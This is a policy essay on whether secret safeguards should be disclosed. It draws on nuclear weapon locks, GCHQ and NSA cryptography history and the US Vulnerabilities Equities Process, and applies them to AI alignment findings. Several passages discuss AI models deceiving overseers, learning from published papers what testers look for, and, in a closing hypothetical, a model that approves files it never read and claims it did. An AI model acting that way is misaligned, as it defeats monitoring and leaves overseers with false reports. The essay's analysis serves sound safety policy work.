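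Knowing that a safeguard exists can be very useful. After the bombing of Hiroshima, every other government knew that a fission weapon would work, so their scientists could proceed with more confidence. Giving other countries that confidence is a disadvantage for a country that has invented a weapon, but it is the purpose of announcing a safeguard.

Knowing what a safeguard achieves lets another country decide whether to build one, and knowing its principle saves engineers from some false starts. Someone would need the design to make an exact copy or to look for a way around it. In 1962 the United States disclosed the existence and purpose of its physical safeguards, and hinted at their principle. Part 1045, the current nuclear regulation, similarly distinguishes a weapon's safety features from its vulnerabilities.

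People who know only the first two layers have to trust the government's account. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which the Air Force has denied. If Blair was right, the official statement that the missiles had locks was true but gave people false confidence. A classified AI program could similarly announce that it monitored its models, and outsiders could not discover whether it ignored most of the alarms.

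### Ding's study of shared and withheld safeguards

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, examines why the United States helped some nuclear states secure their weapons and refused others. He uses archives and interviews to compare four cases. The United States shared basic safeguards with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and complex ones with Russia from the mid-1990s, but withheld complex safeguards from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan around the turn of the century.

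His explanation depends on how complicated the safeguard is:

1. For a simple safeguard, the general idea is enough, because competent engineers can work out the rest.
2. A complex safeguard also requires tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up through practice and cannot fully write down. Scientists have to pass it on in long conversations about real problems.
3. In those conversations, either side might reveal a weapon secret by accident or suspect the other of fishing for one.
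4. Scientists will take that risk only if they have already worked together enough to trust each other and to know which subjects to avoid.

Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* quotes the main claim, that technical cooperation is "crucial to building the trust for scientists to transfer tacit knowledge".

American and Russian weapons laboratories began visiting each other as the Soviet Union collapsed, and later ran joint experiments. Many of the scientists already knew each other when the two governments signed an agreement in December 1994 that let scientists from both countries exchange unclassified information on the safety and security of warheads.

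China had weaker ties with the United States. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos until 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was eager to learn from the Americans. When China asked for help with weapon locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. The two countries' laboratories began working together that decade, but accusations of Chinese espionage soon ended the contacts.

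After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The United States spent about $100 million over the next six years on security for Pakistan's arsenal, including training, helicopters and night-vision equipment, but did not share its locks. American officials worried about whether sharing them was legal and about exposing their own designs, while Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. The two countries' weapons scientists had hardly worked together, so they had no easy way to resolve these concerns.

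Ding's theory helps explain why the United States shared an idea with its main enemy just after the Cuban missile crisis, but withheld technology from Pakistan when it badly needed Pakistan's help. If sharing depended only on political friendship, we would expect the opposite.

Other explanations also fit, though, and four cases are too few to rule them out. Russia's warheads were already about as advanced as America's, so it had less to learn from an accidental disclosure, while China and Pakistan could have learned a lot. Pakistan was also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American law limits the sharing of Restricted Data with any country. The transfers also differed widely, since the Soviet Union got little more than a general description and Russia got years of laboratory visits. The study explains when the United States offered help, not whether the help made anyone's weapons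 safer.

The study suggests that a state AI program might need more than permission to publish. A short paper would be enough to describe a test, but the program's staff might have to work with outside researchers for months to explain why a monitor worked on one model and failed on another. If they had been cut off from outsiders for five years, neither side would know what it could safely discuss. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues similarly that later cooperation between governments may depend on experts meeting now.

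Such contacts are easy to lose. China and the United States opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear threats. Experts met unofficially at the center in July 2026 to continue the discussion.

### When a lock reveals the weapon

The main objection to sharing safeguards is that a detailed description of one can reveal the design of the weapon it protects. To explain why a lock sits in a particular place, an engineer may have to explain which parts of the warhead it controls and what a thief could reach from outside. The United States had this fear about sharing safeguards with China. The description could also help someone who had stolen an American weapon defeat its lock.

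The usual reply is that general guidance can still help a lot. A government can tell a rival to keep codes away from weapons, limit the number of wrong tries, and ensure that removing the lock disables the warhead. None of this advice reveals the layout of an American warhead. RAND makes a similar suggestion for AI. It warns that the United States might advance China's capabilities while trying to make Chinese AI safer, and thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting.

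Sharing only a general description works well for the simple locks of 1962, which competent engineers could build from it. It works less well for the complex safeguards in Ding's later cases, where recipients asked for help because they lacked the details, so general advice leaves them the hardest part of the work.

A lock can increase risk even if sharing it reveals nothing secret. A government that trusts its locks may feel able to keep warheads fully assembled and spread them among more units, which gives thieves more chances and officers less time to correct a mistake. The arsenal as a whole would then be more dangerous, even though each weapon was safer. Similarly, a company with a good deception monitor might give its AI systems wider permissions than it otherwise would. This is a reason to publish the monitor's failure rate along with the monitor.

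*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether joint safety research might help a rival gain capabilities, leak sensitive information, or give a partner a way to do harm. The last of these risks resembles Pakistan's worry about a hidden switch. The paper finds that shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems may be suitable for rivals to work on together.

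### Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

The comparison with nuclear weapon locks holds for the basic motive. If a rival loses control of a powerful AI system, the damage may spread beyond that country, so a government has a selfish reason to tell the rival how to keep control. The comparison also holds fairly well for safeguards that developers add after training a model, such as monitors, filters and limits on what the system may do. The program could describe how its monitor works without revealing how it trained the model, and outsiders could build their own version and test it on their own systems.

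The closest AI equivalent of a PAL would be a lock that stops people from running a stolen model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI" and treats Ding's study as a source of lessons about its feasibility. But a PAL stops unauthorized people from using a weapon, while alignment research is mostly about systems that misbehave when authorized people use them, such as a model that could deceive its overseers even if its weights were well secured.

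Unlike a warhead, a language model might also learn about its own safeguards. Developers train language models on huge amounts of published text, which may include papers on how to catch deceptive models, and a later model might learn from such a paper what its testers look for. This is a reason to keep some test questions and monitor designs unpublished even if no rival government would gain anything from them. Sharing them privately with outside researchers would avoid much of the problem.

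The biggest difference is that engineers can add a lock to a finished weapon, whereas an alignment method may be part of how developers train the system. A better comparison for such a method is an explosive that is hard to set off by accident. It makes the warhead safer, but it is also one of its main components, so its recipe is weapon information.

The four layers offer less protection for a method of this kind. A rival who learns the principle of a weapon lock still has years of engineering to do, but the principle of a training method may be a single sentence, such as "reward the model for admitting that it could not finish the task", which a competent team could try the same week. If the method also made models more capable, explaining the principle would give away a capability secret, even if the program kept every design detail secret. The program could still announce that the failure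 existed and that a change in training had fixed it. Outside researchers would then know that a solution was possible, which is roughly what a Soviet reader could have learned about weapon safeguards in 1962, but they would have to find it themselves.

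## Secret cryptography research and what outsiders had to rediscover

Several times in the late twentieth century, cryptographers outside government had to rediscover what secret researchers already knew, and we can tell from the dates how long it took them. Cryptography resembles AI more than reactors or warheads do, because its products are mathematics and software that a private researcher can study without special materials. Attack and defense in cryptography also depend on the same knowledge. Someone who knows how to break a cipher knows what a better one must resist, so an agency can rarely explain a defense without revealing an attack. An AI tester who learns how to make a model evade its monitors has much the same problem.

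### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key for decrypting it.

James Ellis, who worked for Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart of the NSA, showed in January 1970 that people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. He started from an American idea for protecting telephone calls, in which the receiver adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so the sender needs no key. The US government had promptly classified that idea too, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. Ellis's own scheme needed tables far too large to use. His colleague Clifford Cocks found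 a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in January 1974.

Cocks's method is a version of what is now called RSA, after Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who discovered it at MIT. Suppose the recipient picks the prime numbers 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Only someone who knows the two primes can easily work out that the secret power is 7. Factoring 33 is easy, but nobody knows how to factor the product of two sufficiently large primes in a reasonable time.

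Williamson's method works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, the recipient adds a second padlock and posts it back, the sender removes the first padlock and posts it again, and the recipient removes the second. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* points out that because the box travels three times, the method transmits three bits for each bit of the message.

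The academics knew none of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford and Ralph Merkle at Berkeley proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, and the MIT group announced RSA in April 1977, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ellis died that November. His own history of the discovery was on the web by 16 December, when the cryptographer Matt Blaze told a mailing list about it (Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*).

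| Idea | GCHQ | Outsiders | Outsiders' delay | Time until GCHQ's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | 27 years 11 months |
| A method that relies on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | RSA, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | 24 years 1 month |
| A method that relies on powers of numbers | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months | 23 years 11 months |

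The last row slightly overstates GCHQ's lead. Diffie and Hellman's method is simpler than the padlock method, and Williamson did not write up a version that closely matched it until August 1976, three months before their paper appeared.

Outsiders therefore caught up in three to seven years, and the official release came about two decades later, too late to change much except who got the credit. A shorter time limit on secrecy would not have helped much. If GCHQ had followed the ten-year default in the current American executive order, Ellis's paper would have become public in 1980 and Cocks's in 1983, both after the academics had published. GCHQ released two of Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech its director gave at MIT in 2016, as The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports.

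The academics also did more with the idea. Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. By 1986 researchers had devised practical ways for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. GCHQ was still considering possible applications at the end of 1977. Banks and computer companies needed to communicate securely with strangers and a spy agency mostly didn't, so the comparison is a little unfair. But that difference is also a reason to publish, since the inventors of a technique may not be the people with the most use for it.

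### A secret attack on the Data Encryption Standard

IBM began work on the Data Encryption Standard (DES) after a bank asked for a way to encrypt traffic from its cash machines, and the NSA gave technical advice. The government adopted the cipher as a national standard in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons for its design. The public had the cipher's protection long before Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

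DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits and scrambles each block in 16 rounds. Each round combines half the block with bits of the secret key using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The round then looks up the results in eight tables called S-boxes, which turn each group of six bits into four bits.

IBM designed the S-boxes to resist an attack now known as differential cryptanalysis, which works roughly like this:

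1. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way.
2. The key cancels out of the difference. If the inputs are 1011 and 0011 and the key bits are 0110, the results are 1101 and 0101. The attacker knows neither result, but knows that they differ only in the first bit, whatever the key is.
3. The S-boxes blur this difference, but not evenly. In one of them, a particular input difference produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when an even spread would give 2.
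4. The attacker links these biases from round to round to predict the difference between the two encrypted messages. When a pair matches the prediction, the attacker can work backwards to bits of the key.

IBM's rules capped every such bias at 8 pairs in 32 and forced most differences to spread to many S-boxes. The attacker's best remaining pattern holds 35 times in 8,192 and has to hold once every two rounds. The attacker can skip some rounds at the beginning and end, but the pattern must still hold for about 12 rounds, which means six successes in a row. The chance of that is (35/8,192)⁶, or about one in 160 trillion. The published attack on DES needs close to 160 trillion chosen messages, which the target machine would take five years to encrypt at a million messages a second.

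The IBM team that designed the cipher DES knew about an attack called differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, they kept quiet about the design because explaining it would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the technique in Israel in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990, using it against a Japanese cipher called FEAL. Outsiders thus took about 16 years to find the attack, and waited four more for Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, to confirm that the designers had known about it.

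Many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the S-boxes. The Senate investigated in 1978, but its study was classified, and the public got only a summary, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*. Fourteen years later, the NSA was still citing the committee's finding that the agency had not tampered with the design, this time in written answers to a Houston newspaper reporter. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) reproduces those answers in full. They do not mention differential cryptanalysis, although it was public by then.

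The critics were wrong about the S-boxes but right that the 56-bit key was too short. The NSA had pressed IBM to shorten it. The key length was public, so outsiders could work out the cost of a machine that tried every key, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days. Outsiders had no comparable way to judge the S-boxes until they knew the attack.

### The unexplained correction to SHA

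The NSA also designed the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which the government adopted in 1993. A hash function condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and it is secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. SHA's fingerprints are 160 bits long, and finding such a pair should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts if a function of this kind is sound.

In 1995 the government replaced SHA, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, with SHA-1, which differed by one small operation. The NSA said the change corrected a flaw but did not say what the flaw was. In 1998 two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, described a way to find two inputs with the same SHA fingerprint in about 2⁶¹ attempts, roughly 500,000 times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ that brute force would take. Their method did not work on SHA-1. In 2004 Joux and others produced two such inputs for the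 original SHA.

The correction therefore seems to have been genuine, though nobody outside the NSA can be sure that Chabaud and Joux found the same flaw the NSA had found. They needed about three years, whereas outsiders took 16 to rediscover differential cryptanalysis. They may have been faster partly because the NSA had announced that a flaw existed, and the published fix let anyone compare the two versions to see where it probably was. Researchers found weaknesses in the corrected version, SHA-1, in 2005 and produced two files with the same fingerprint in 2017.

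### Releasing a fix without the reason for it

DES shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of releasing a safe product while keeping secret what makes it safe. Its users had a cipher that resisted an attack they had never heard of, and they got it without waiting for declassification. If IBM had published its reasons for the design in 1977, foreign governments could have strengthened their own ciphers, and criminals could have attacked commercial ciphers that nobody had yet replaced. For someone who only wanted to protect a bank transfer, the secret fix was almost as good as a public one.

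Outside researchers lost more, because they could neither check the claim that DES was sound nor use the knowledge in their own work. The designers of FEAL, a cipher proposed in the 1980s, did not know about differential cryptanalysis, and attacks of that kind broke it within a few years. Secrecy also hid a gap in DES itself. One of IBM's rules required that no single output bit of an S-box be too close to a simple sum of its input bits. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed an attack that exploits combinations of output bits, and Coppersmith did not recall the team having ruled those out. The attack was still impractical, but it needed less data than the differential one. If the rule had been public for 16 years, someone might well have asked why it covered only single bits.

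IBM could have published that rule alone, because it points towards Matsui's attack and not the one the NSA wanted to hide. Most of the other rules specify what must happen when two inputs differ, and a competent reader would soon have guessed why. An agency that wants to release part of an explanation therefore has to consider each rule separately. It may still not keep the rest secret for long, since Hellman and other outsiders had worked out several of the rules from the published tables by 1976.

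The DES arrangement would protect fewer people in AI. Many organizations used the same cipher, so fixing it once protected all of them. AI developers train their own models, so if a state program quietly stopped its own model from deceiving testers, a company whose model had the same fault would gain nothing. The arrangement could work for a component that others can adopt whole, such as a finished monitor for a popular open-weight model. Outsiders could then try to defeat the monitor, as cryptographers tried to break DES, even if the program did not explain how it had chosen the training examples. If outsiders could use the monitor only through the program's own servers, they would be in a much weaker position than the cryptographers, who could inspect every table in the cipher.

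### Voluntary review of academic papers

The NSA also tried to influence what outsiders published once they were making their own discoveries. In 1977, an NSA employee warned the organizers of a conference at Cornell that papers on cryptography might break arms export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. The conference went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). In 1978, a Justice Department memorandum concluded that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing was unconstitutional, as *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) recounts.

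The government would have liked the same "born classified" power over cryptography that it had over nuclear information, according to Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. At the request of the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, the American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, with eight members from the academic world and one from the NSA. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed. In January 1981 it approved a two-year trial of a voluntary system:

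1. The NSA consulted the professional societies and announced which subjects it wanted to see.
2. Authors could send it a manuscript at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
3. The NSA promptly returned the manuscript with any changes, cuts or delays it proposed, and explained them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two of whom the NSA's director appointed and three the president's science adviser.
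5. The author could still ignore the result.

Only George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, dissented. He thought that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review, and that insecure banks and businesses were a greater danger to the country than published papers. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on one of his inventions, then lifted it about two months later after an outcry.

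Many researchers seem to have taken part in the system, although Pierce judged it a failure and quoted a 1982 book which said that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, according to Wallerstein. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500, according to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*. That is more than 80 a year, from a field that had published fewer than 100 a year in 1982. The field was growing, so many authors may still have stayed out. At least once, a researcher did not publish because the NSA asked them not to.

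The NSA got more from the arrangement than authors did. It saw new work early and, as Landau remarks, it is easier to follow the competition if they send you their papers. Authors learned whether the NSA objected, but not what it already knew. The NSA might have asked an author who had rediscovered differential cryptanalysis to stay silent, but it probably would not have told them that DES already resisted the attack.

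An episode in 1987 illustrates one advantage of review by people who know the field. Shamir and two colleagues had applied for a US patent on a way to prove one's identity, and the Army had the patent office impose a secrecy order. The Army's reviewers did not realize that the inventors were Israeli or that they had already lectured on the work in three parts of the world. American computer scientists called the NSA, and the order was lifted within two days. The NSA never admitted any role, but Shamir publicly thanked it.

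The voluntary system probably faded because it could not stop a "blockbuster" paper from slipping through, which was the NSA's main worry. Authors were free to skip review, and those who took part could still send copies to colleagues while they waited. More companies and foreign researchers were also entering the field. The government found products easier to control than papers. In 1992 it agreed to quick export approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month. American companies did not want to make two versions of their products, so customers at home often got weak encryption too. Researchers could now read how to build a strong cipher while ordinary users struggled to buy one, the reverse of what had happened with DES. The government largely gave up these controls in 2000.

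Wallerstein doubted that the voluntary system would suit other sciences. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, an agency that understood their work, and very few papers that caused concern. A state AI program would have the expertise, but it would face thousands of papers a year and could easily fall behind. Such a system also wouldn't help the program's own staff publish, because it covered papers by private researchers and released nothing the NSA had discovered.

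In the mid-1990s Congress asked for a study of cryptography policy, and 13 of the 16 experts who spent 18 months on it received clearances and saw the secret material. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996), the panel's report, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm and recommended looser export controls. Many of the panelists were former officials, and critics of the government had expected them to support its policy, according to Diffie and Landau. The report had no visible effect at first, but a similar panel could examine a state AI program's secret reasons for trusting a safeguard and tell the public whether it found them convincing. The Senate committee had done something like this for DES in 1978. It cleared the NSA of tampering and, according to the NSA's answers to Abernathy, found the cipher more than adequate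 for at least five to ten years. But the public had to trust the committee, and Abernathy was still asking about hidden weaknesses in 1992.

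## How the US government decides whether to disclose software flaws

IBM and the NSA kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis partly because it worked against other countries' ciphers. US agencies face the same choice whenever they find a flaw in commercial software. If they tell the software's maker, it can repair the flaw for everyone, but American spies can no longer use the flaw to break into a target's computer. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the interests each agency has at stake. Officials consider one finding at a time, with deadlines of days rather than years.

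The government created the process in 2010 but kept its existence classified until 2014, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use for encryption, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and revealed the process to support its denial. Michael Daniel, who had been President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, later said that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws and that it did not bring them to the National Security Council. Because the process was secret, people outside the government had little chance to object that agencies were not following it.

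### The 2017 charter step by step

A lawsuit brought the first charter into the open in 2016. The White House published a revised one in November 2017, after a leak of NSA hacking tools had led to demands for more openness, as Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reported. The process covers zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the vendor does not know about. It works like this:

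1. **Submission.** The agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or withholding it.
2. **Notice.** The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies. They have five days to say whether the decision would affect their work.
3. **Interests.** The agencies consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair. Against this they set its value for intelligence, police work and military operations, and whether another method would do instead. They also consider relations with industry and with other countries.
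4. **Discussion.** Specialists from the agencies that disagree try to reach a consensus.
5. **Vote.** If they fail, a review board with members from ten departments and agencies takes a majority vote.
6. **Appeal.** An agency that loses can take the dispute to more senior officials through the National Security Council.
7. **Disclosure or re-examination.** If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw should tell the vendor within seven business days. Otherwise the board reconsiders every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw, members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.
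8. **Reporting.** The secretariat writes an annual report with an unclassified summary.

The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, whereas the executive order on classification presumes against disclosure. Instead of fully disclosing or withholding a flaw, the board can tell only selected organizations, limit how agencies use it, or inform the vendor by "indirect means", a term the government has not explained.

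The process still seems to exist, since *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) called for changes to it in September 2026, on the grounds that AI was about to uncover many more flaws. But Congress has put only the reporting requirement into law. A president can change everything else and has to notify only the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, had earlier told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the presumption, so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless there was a reason to disclose it.

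### What the published figures count

The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public through the process in fiscal year 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the other ten were flaws that the board had voted to keep secret in at least one earlier year. Senator Ron Wyden published the one-page document in January 2025. The law requires similar figures going back to 2018, but no other year's had appeared by the time Zero Day wrote about the document.

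The page omits the number of flaws that the board reviewed, the number it kept and the number that agencies exempted from review. The law also requires a count of the disclosed flaws that vendors then repaired. The office reported this as "unknown", because the intelligence agencies do not collect the information.

Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws that went through review. In 2015, the NSA said it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The other 9 percent included some that vendors had fixed before the NSA told them. The figure excluded flaws in foreign products that nobody in the United States used, such as a Chinese product sold only in China.

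The 90 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 2023 figures. If the board disclosed 90 percent of new submissions at their first review, 29 disclosures would imply about 32 submissions and only three flaws kept that year. Yet the board also released ten older flaws in 2023, which would have taken more than three years to accumulate at that rate. It may have been clearing a backlog, or the 90 percent may include flaws that it kept at first and released later. In the second case, a flaw would count as disclosed even if spies had used it for six years first.

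Counting flaws also gives a trivial one the same weight as a disastrous one. The government could disclose 39 minor flaws, keep secret one that gave access to most of the world's office computers, and accurately report a disclosure rate of 97.5 percent.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was the NSA's program for exploiting a flaw of that kind in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers. An attacker who used it could take over a machine without the owner clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and that some of them had worried about what would happen if it leaked.

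In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of these tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. How they obtained it has never become public.

The damage came from two attacks that, as Flashpoint (2017) describes, spread rapidly through the Windows flaw:

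- WannaCry, which the United States blamed on North Korea, began on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. English hospitals and clinics canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments.
- NotPetya, which the United States blamed on the Russian military, began in Ukraine on 27 June. It destroyed data at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

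In the NSA's defense, the repair was available 59 days before WannaCry, so many victims could have protected themselves. NotPetya also spread with passwords it stole from infected machines, which let it reach some computers that had the repair. Still, if Microsoft had learned of the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would have been vulnerable by 2017, and attackers would not have had a finished NSA tool to copy.

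EternalBlue is good evidence that an agency can lose control of when a secret comes out. It is weaker evidence that the review board makes bad decisions, because nobody has published a record of the board considering this flaw. If the NSA had been using the flaw for more than five years by early 2017, the agency must have found it by about the start of 2012, when, according to Daniel, the NSA was reviewing flaws alone.

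### Objections and the government's replies

Critics object most to the exemptions. Agencies do not have to submit a flaw for review if they bought it under a nondisclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under an agreement that restricts its use. Defenders reply that sellers and allies would otherwise withhold such flaws, and that agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have. But Zero Day explains that sellers usually demand nondisclosure agreements because they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The nondisclosure exemption therefore covers some of the flaws that other people are most likely to have already.

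Another worry is that the agencies that want to use flaws dominate the process. The NSA runs the secretariat, and the CIA and the Justice and Defense Departments all have reasons to keep some flaws secret. The Commerce, Treasury and Energy Departments have more reason to want them fixed, and the NSA also has a defensive mission. Healey and Daniel recall that NSA hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor. The government does not publish the votes, and an aide to Wyden complained that the public does not know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones.

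The board also has no independent check. All its members work for the government, and Wyden's office said the classified report sent to the congressional intelligence committees did not give them enough information for proper oversight. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can estimate the risks well. Even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices or bank machines contain a vulnerable piece of its code.

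The government's main reply is that some flaws are worth keeping. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, who argued that they let the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". This is a good reason not to disclose every flaw automatically, but a weak reason to withhold the number kept, since knowing the total would not help an enemy repair any of them.

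### More people are finding the same flaws

Keeping a flaw secret makes the most sense if nobody else will find it soon, which used to be a reasonable assumption. According to Zero Day, a 2017 RAND study examined one set of flaws that a private seller had offered the government. It found that they generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or a new version of the software happened to remove them.

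AI has made it riskier for the government to keep a flaw secret and bet that no one else will find it. In November 2026 Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, announced that it would publish each flaw 90 days after telling the vendor, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that one reason for the policy is that language models make it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same flaw. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic is cutting its own 90-day limit to 30 days for serious flaws, and that the company says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Neither article says how often flaws are rediscovered.

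Two hypothetical rates show how much the pace of rediscovery could matter. If outsiders find 5 percent of secret flaws each year, a flaw the government keeps secret for seven years has about a 30 percent chance of being found by someone else in that time. At 30 percent a year, the chance is about 92 percent. Annual reviews would also be too slow at the higher rate, because outsiders would find nearly a third of the flaws before the board reviewed them again.

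The government will probably also have more software flaws to consider. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model for hacking by June 2026, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and had given selected institutions access so that they could build defenses. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast with a guest who advises Anthropic, describes this arrangement, Project Glasswing, as an attempt at a private version of the government's equities process.

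Disclosing more flaws will not help if vendors cannot fix them fast enough. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted WannaCry, warned that software maintainers would eventually burn out and give up. As part of the federal response, the White House (2026) announced a clearinghouse in July to coordinate repairs.

### Applying the process to an AI finding

Suppose a state AI program uses its secret model to check software for tampering. Staff discover that after about six hours of continuous work, the model starts approving files it has not read and claiming that it has. They trace the fault to a training step that rewards models for finishing long tasks. Three open-weight models from different developers have the same fault.

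An intelligence agency would soon see a use for this. If a rival's AI systems check code in the same way, American hackers could slip malicious code past them late in a long session. The program would then have to choose, as the NSA did with EternalBlue, between disclosing the flaw and keeping it secret for use in attacks.

The early steps would need only modest changes. The charter's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a checker that approves files without reading them. But it might not cover a model that deceives its testers when no attacker is involved, so an AI version would need a wider definition. The secretariat could still notify the other agencies within a day if their reviewers had access to the program's compartments. Specialists could discuss the finding, the board could vote, and the losing side could appeal.

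The list of interests would also have to include what a rival could learn about building models. When the NSA discloses a flaw in Windows, it loses a way into Windows but reveals little about its own technology. The AI program might have to name one of its training steps. In this example a rival would probably learn little, because three other developers already use the step, but it would learn much more if the step were the program's own invention. The designers of a similar board for alignment findings would also need to decide who represents the companies whose models have the fault.

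The process fails at disclosure because disclosure, like the quiet strengthening of DES, depends on one repair protecting everyone. Each of the other three developers would have to retrain its own model, perhaps over several months, and none could recall the copies people had already downloaded. Retraining might also remove the fault only in the situations the developers thought to test, whereas a software repair usually closes a specific hole.

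Existing practice for flaws that affect several vendors would help a little. In July 2026 the NSA, the US cyber defense agency CISA and three foreign bodies issued guidance on handling reports of flaws. *脆弱性報告を受け付けない企業は危うい？* (2026), from the Japanese news site @IT, summarizes it. The guidance recommends that an outside coordinator, such as CISA, manage cases involving several vendors and help everyone publish at the same time. A coordinator could contact the three known developers, but the fault may be in every model that anyone trained in this way, including private ones that the program has never seen. Warning all their owners would practically mean telling the public, including attackers. The guidance also recommends nonpublic procedures for software that only the government uses. If the program applied that rule to its own model, it could keep the report secret even though companies were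 using models with the same fault.

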